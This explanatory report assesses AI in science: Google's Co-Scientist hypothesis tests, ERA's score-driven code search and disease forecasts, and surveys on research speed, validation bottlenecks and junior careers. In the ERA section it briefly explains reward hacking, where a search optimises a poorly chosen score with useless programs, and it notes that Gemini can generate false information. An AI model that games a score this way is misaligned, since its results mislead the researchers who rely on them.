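The experiment tested too few targets to support much of a comparison between the AI's picks and Peltz's. Two of the five targets worked, and both were among the AI's three picks. If it made no difference who picked the targets, this would happen by chance 3 times in 10, because three of the ten possible pairs of targets consist only of AI picks. Even if all three of the AI's picks had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 10. No outcome could therefore have met the 1-in-20 standard that biologists commonly use.

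Scientists also disagree about how new the idea was. The most promising drug was vorinostat, an HDAC blocker already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment. In the organoids it reduced scarring and seemed to help healthy liver cells grow. Peltz, who was working on a grant application in this area, told Dolan that the suggestion surprised him. He found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in a medical database, but only seven mentioned vorinostat and only two had directly studied it as a treatment. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis and that the result was not new.

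Both can be right, because O'Reilly was describing what specialists know about these kinds of drug, while Peltz was counting papers on one drug in one organ. Co-Scientist seems to have picked up an idea that a few people had explored but most had ignored. This is useful and fits Matias's description of the system as a polymath in your pocket, but other researchers had already linked this cancer drug to the liver.

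The experiment did not show whether vorinostat could reduce established fibrosis, and patients who need treatment already have scarring. In November 2025 Peltz's team was still using organoids to find out. He was also talking to drug companies and other organisations about testing the drug as a treatment.

### The "decade in two days"

The best-known test used a problem from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London, who study how genes for antibiotic resistance spread among bacteria. Live Science's headline, *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, was typical of the coverage.

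Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Because the tail has to fit the bacterium, most phages can infect only one species or even one strain. Some stretches of bacterial DNA use phages to spread, and one family of them, known as cf-PICIs, makes its own heads but no tails. The Imperial team had found identical cf-PICIs in many different species, which was puzzling if they depended on phages that could each infect so few kinds of bacteria.

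Over years of experiments, the team found that infected bacteria release the tailless heads, which then pick up tails from phages of other species outside the cell. With a new tail, a head can deliver its DNA to a new kind of bacterium. The team had not published this when Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one was that the heads interact with the tails of many phages. Costa later said he was very surprised because "the main hypothesis was a mirror of the experimental results", according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

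The headline compares different tasks, since the Imperial team spent years finding the puzzle, forming hypotheses and running the experiments that proved one of them, whereas Co-Scientist only had to form a hypothesis. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was right. Accounts also differ on how long the team's work took. Costa describes "several years", while *Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay mainly about how scientists will manage to test so many AI-generated ideas, gives "most of a decade".

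Co-Scientist was also given more of the answer than the headline implies. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the team had supplied it with their own 2023 paper, whose title includes the finding that the cf-PICI family "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The system still had to work out that cf-PICIs can take tails from phages of many species, which explains how they cross between hosts. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. Gottweis and colleagues write that it had "only minimal background information", which is a fair description of the amount but omits how relevant the information was.

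Penadés still had good reasons to be impressed. His team had known the 2023 results better than anyone and had needed years to reach the answer. In an interview quoted in thinkmicrobe's *ay ay ay ai*, he said that the four other suggestions all made sense and that his team was now working on one it had never considered. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues also put the problem to other language models in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), and Dolan reports that none of them produced the right hypothesis. If the answer had been obvious from the published record, at least one of them should have found it.

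The test was cleverly designed, because the researchers already had an unpublished answer and could mark the AI's work at once instead of waiting years for an experiment. But Penadés knew the solution when he wrote the question, so unlike a scientist in the middle of a project, he knew which puzzle was solvable and which background mattered. The test was also only one question, so it can't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis would be right. The suggestion that had never occurred to his team may turn out to be a better test, since nobody knew the answer in advance.

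### What the developers say is missing

None of the three tests involved animals or patients. Gottweis and colleagues describe the leukaemia experiments as a quick check before more expensive studies, and warn that strong results in cells do not guarantee that a drug will work in a living body. The body may not absorb enough of the drug, or may break it down too fast. The drug may also cause side effects that cannot be seen in a dish of cells, and the tissue around a tumour can help the tumour resist treatment.

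The developers also point to weaknesses in the literature Co-Scientist uses. It relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind a paywall and present an old idea as new. It has little access to the results of failed experiments, because scientists seldom publish them, and may recommend something that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned. If a published finding is wrong, the system can build on the error. Gemini can also generate false information. The developers also worry that scientists who depend on such systems could think less critically or pursue similar ideas.

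Another limit of the tests is that they used Gemini 2.0, so they probably understate what the system could do with a newer model. When the paper appeared in *Nature*, its authors named Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 as models that could replace Gemini 2.0 without retraining the wider system, and they expect much better hypotheses as a result. To find out how much better, researchers would have to test the new hypotheses in the laboratory, including some low-ranked ones to see whether the rankings predict what works.

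## Benchmarks and surveys: does research itself go faster?

Testing Co-Scientist's hypotheses took laboratories and living cells. Answers to some other scientific problems are easier to check because a computer can score them immediately. Google built ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) for these problems. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), including Matias, described it in a September preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, and *Nature* published the paper in May 2026.

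### How ERA improves a program

The user gives ERA a problem, some data and a way to score the results. If the problem is to forecast hospital admissions, the score could be the gap between forecast and actual admissions. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it. The model then rewrites the program to try to improve the score. ERA keeps every version in a tree, where each version branches into its revisions.

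Always revising the best version can lead to a dead end, since a weaker version may have a design with more room to improve. ERA therefore revises the version with the highest value of

rank + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

Here "rank" reflects how a version's score compares with the others, and n is the number of versions so far. V counts the version itself and all its descendants, and N is the sum of V over the whole tree. The constant c, which the developers set to 1, controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as a version gains descendants, so the search eventually selects neglected versions. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 versions.

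The developers compared this search with taking the best of 1,000 separate attempts, using two tasks and five language models. The search did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although a few margins were no larger than the usual variation between runs. Building on earlier attempts therefore seems to work better than making many separate ones.

### Results on past data and live forecasts

Biologists can measure gene activity in single cells, but data from different laboratories differ for technical as well as biological reasons. "Batch integration" software tries to remove the technical differences and keep the biological ones. A public leaderboard called OpenProblems scores such software on 13 measures. Aygün and colleagues let ERA improve its programs on a separate dataset, then ran them on the leaderboard's 1.7 million cells. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard.

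The best one scored 14% higher than the top published method. It corrected the data with one existing method, ComBat, before applying another, BBKNN. Most of the others that beat the leaderboard also combined methods. The developers asked ERA to merge 55 pairs of methods, and 29 of the results beat the leaderboard. Only one of the 12 ideas that Co-Scientist supplied for the same task beat it.

The developers tested ERA's COVID-19 forecasts against those from a competition coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Dozens of expert teams predict hospital admissions up to about a month ahead, and the organisers combine the predictions into one forecast, which has long been the standard to beat. The score penalises both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. On data from the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts averaged 26, compared with 29 for the combined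 forecast. ERA also produced 14 models that beat the combined forecast, but that comparison covered only three forecast dates.

The developers ran these tests after the outcomes were known. ERA chose its model for each period using only earlier weeks. But the developers used data as it stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the human teams had to use each week's early, incomplete reports. Later corrections to the data may have given ERA an advantage.

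Live forecasts do not have this problem. Google began submitting them every week in November 2025, for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of the machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC's combined forecasts. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) ranked Google first for average accuracy over the season on all three viruses in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, also consults on the project, as Google Research (2026) disclosed. His dual role matters less than it might because Google had to submit its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. These forecasts are the best evidence that ERA can do expert work on a real problem.

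### Why the method needs a score

Dorfman and Brenner (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance*, call the problems that suit ERA "scorable tasks". The search improves whatever the score measures, so a badly chosen score can reward useless programs, which researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues found they could prevent this in their forecasts by measuring errors on a logarithmic scale, which counts each error relative to the number of admissions.

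Many scientific questions have no score until someone does an experiment. To score the idea that KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells, someone had to grow the cells and add the drug. ERA has come closer to explaining a mechanism in work on a simulated zebrafish. Given a diagram of which neurons connect, it proposed circuits that explain how the fish reacts to moving stripes, and the circuits also worked for stripes not used in tuning. But the people who built the simulation already knew its circuits, so they could check the answer in a way that biologists studying a real fish can't.

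Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from making a scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theories. They expect research to accelerate greatly in fields where machines can score solutions. The time savings in those fields are easy to believe. Qian-Ze Zhu, a doctoral student who worked on the project, said in Harvard SEAS's *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research* that implementing one method might once have taken her a week, and that she can now run several in parallel in a few hours.

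### What scientists report

Most research mixes coding with reading, writing, experiments and administration, so a faster program may not make a project much faster. To study research as a whole, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million Gemini interactions and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They used language models mainly for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own field.

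The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and put most of that time back into research. That average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all scientists must be lower. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produces. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

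About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues did not examine the quality of those hypotheses, as Codreanu explained to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Leaving weak hypotheses untested would be little loss. A backlog could also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a laboratory losing staff.

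All these figures depend on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which Hall notes may over-represent frequent AI users. Of the study's 18 authors, 15 work for or are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. Google has a commercial interest in the seven-hour figure but less to gain from the findings about checking and backlogs, so those findings are somewhat more credible.

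OpenAI's own study has similar limits. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people who had already chosen to use the product.

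### Independent evidence

Publication records avoid the problem of self-report. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025 used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The researchers still found an advantage when they compared scientists at similar points early in their careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists may still be more likely to adopt AI, and more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

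The same study found that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread out. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. AI papers seem to cluster where data are plentiful. James Evans, one of the researchers, told WKMS (2026) that science was narrowing around what the tools can do.

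A 4.63% difference is modest, and the study can't establish that AI caused it. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could be narrower as a group without making science as a whole much narrower. Most used older kinds of machine learning, although the early data on language models look similar. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists reported broader research agendas, but about half said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

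AlphaFold had the opposite effect on choice of topic. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied what happened after July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% compared with research on proteins that already had one. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of AI users with non-users, because everyone got the predictions at once. But Hill and Stein have found no sign so far that early drug development has moved towards the newly accessible proteins, and any benefit to patients is still some way off.

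### The validation bottleneck

A validation bottleneck occurs when researchers produce ideas faster than they can test them. Annalisa Pawlosky of the Co-Scientist team gave Buntz an example from research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Turning patients' cells into motor neurons takes about three months, and aging or stressing the neurons takes another eight to twelve weeks. Preparing the cells therefore takes about five to six months, however quickly researchers think of the experiment.

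Suppose it used to take two months to form a hypothesis, and AI cuts this to two days. If the cell work still takes 5.5 months, the whole project falls from 7.5 months to about 5.6. The first step is 30 times faster, but the project is only about 1.35 times faster. In general, if a step takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. In this example f is 2/7.5, or about 0.27, and s is 30. Even if the hypothesis took no time at all, the project would be only 1.36 times faster.

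This assumes that the first hypothesis is right. If a laboratory tests hypotheses one after another and one in four succeeds, it needs four attempts on average. The quality of the ideas then matters much more than the speed at which they arrive, as these invented success rates show:

| Time to form a hypothesis | Share that succeed | Average time to a success |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1 in 4 | 30 months |
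| Two days | 1 in 4 | 22 months |
| Two days | 1 in 2 | 11 months |
| Two days | 1 in 6 | 33 months |

An AI that doubled the success rate would make this research 2.7 times faster, but one that produced poorer ideas quickly could slow it down. Nobody has yet measured how Co-Scientist changes the success rate across many projects, so its effect on the speed of laboratory research is unknown. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) still described the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short.

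### Mathematics

Mathematicians can avoid most of this delay. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so the AI can find errors and try again without waiting for a laboratory. AI has plainly sped up research in mathematics. Chu (2026) reports in *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* that in 2026, AI agents took hours to solve major open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, said that her field had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years.

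Even there, people can become the slow step. Thang Luong, who led a Google DeepMind project on mathematical proofs, warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than humans can review them. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to understand why the result is true and use the idea elsewhere.

### Ways to test more ideas

Automated laboratories are the most direct answer. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that so far they can run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. They can also be prohibitively expensive. Robots can't make cells grow faster either, so the wait in the ALS example would still be 5.5 months.

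An automated laboratory could, however, prepare many sets of cells at once. If each hypothesis independently has a one-in-four chance of being right, testing four together gives a 68% chance of at least one success in a single round (1 − 0.75⁴). Automation can therefore speed up a search considerably without shortening any one experiment.

Better ranking would help laboratories that can run only a few tests. Codreanu told Gamble that he was optimistic about AI scoring hypotheses on how feasible, novel and valuable they are. These aims can conflict, because the easiest hypothesis to test may be the least interesting. A ranking system also needs to learn from experimental results, which Co-Scientist's ratings do not use.

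Laboratories could also do more experiments if they had more money. Google DeepMind argues that governments should invest in shared experimental facilities, and warns them not to treat AI agents as a reason to spend less on science. The company has set up a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and is paying independent scientists to test hypotheses that they develop with AI. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth is sceptical of funders who assume that AI speeds up research in general. He repeats another analysis's comparison with adding lanes to a road when the delay is at the tollbooth. Funding for experiments does at least address the step that causes the delay.

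### Researchers' jobs and training

If experiments become the scarce resource, laboratories may need more people to run them, which would support Matias's forecast that AI will create a need for more researchers. Hill and Stein's findings on AlphaFold also offer some support. Scientists kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seemed to use AlphaFold's predictions to help them. But Hill and Stein measured research output, and the number of jobs could have changed differently.

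Less encouragingly, Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differed much less, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Keeping the same number of places for juniors would require about 45% more teams. That could happen if AI makes it cheaper to start a project, but the extra teams would also need funding. The gap may partly reflect the kind of research, since computational projects probably need fewer people than laboratory ones.

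Junior scientists who used AI took an estimated 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not. This fits Matias's expectation that AI will let people direct research earlier in their careers, but it does not rule out that fewer people are getting a start in science at all.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that AI agents could de-skill new scientists before they develop the judgement to use these tools well, and that junior scientists may worry about institutions spending on computing instead of staff. It suggests that graduate training may need periods without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

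Mathematics may be the first field to show whether AI will leave enough work for people. Alex Davies, who helps lead Google DeepMind's work on AI for mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and choose which questions to pursue. Those jobs are important, but a field could need far fewer people to do them.
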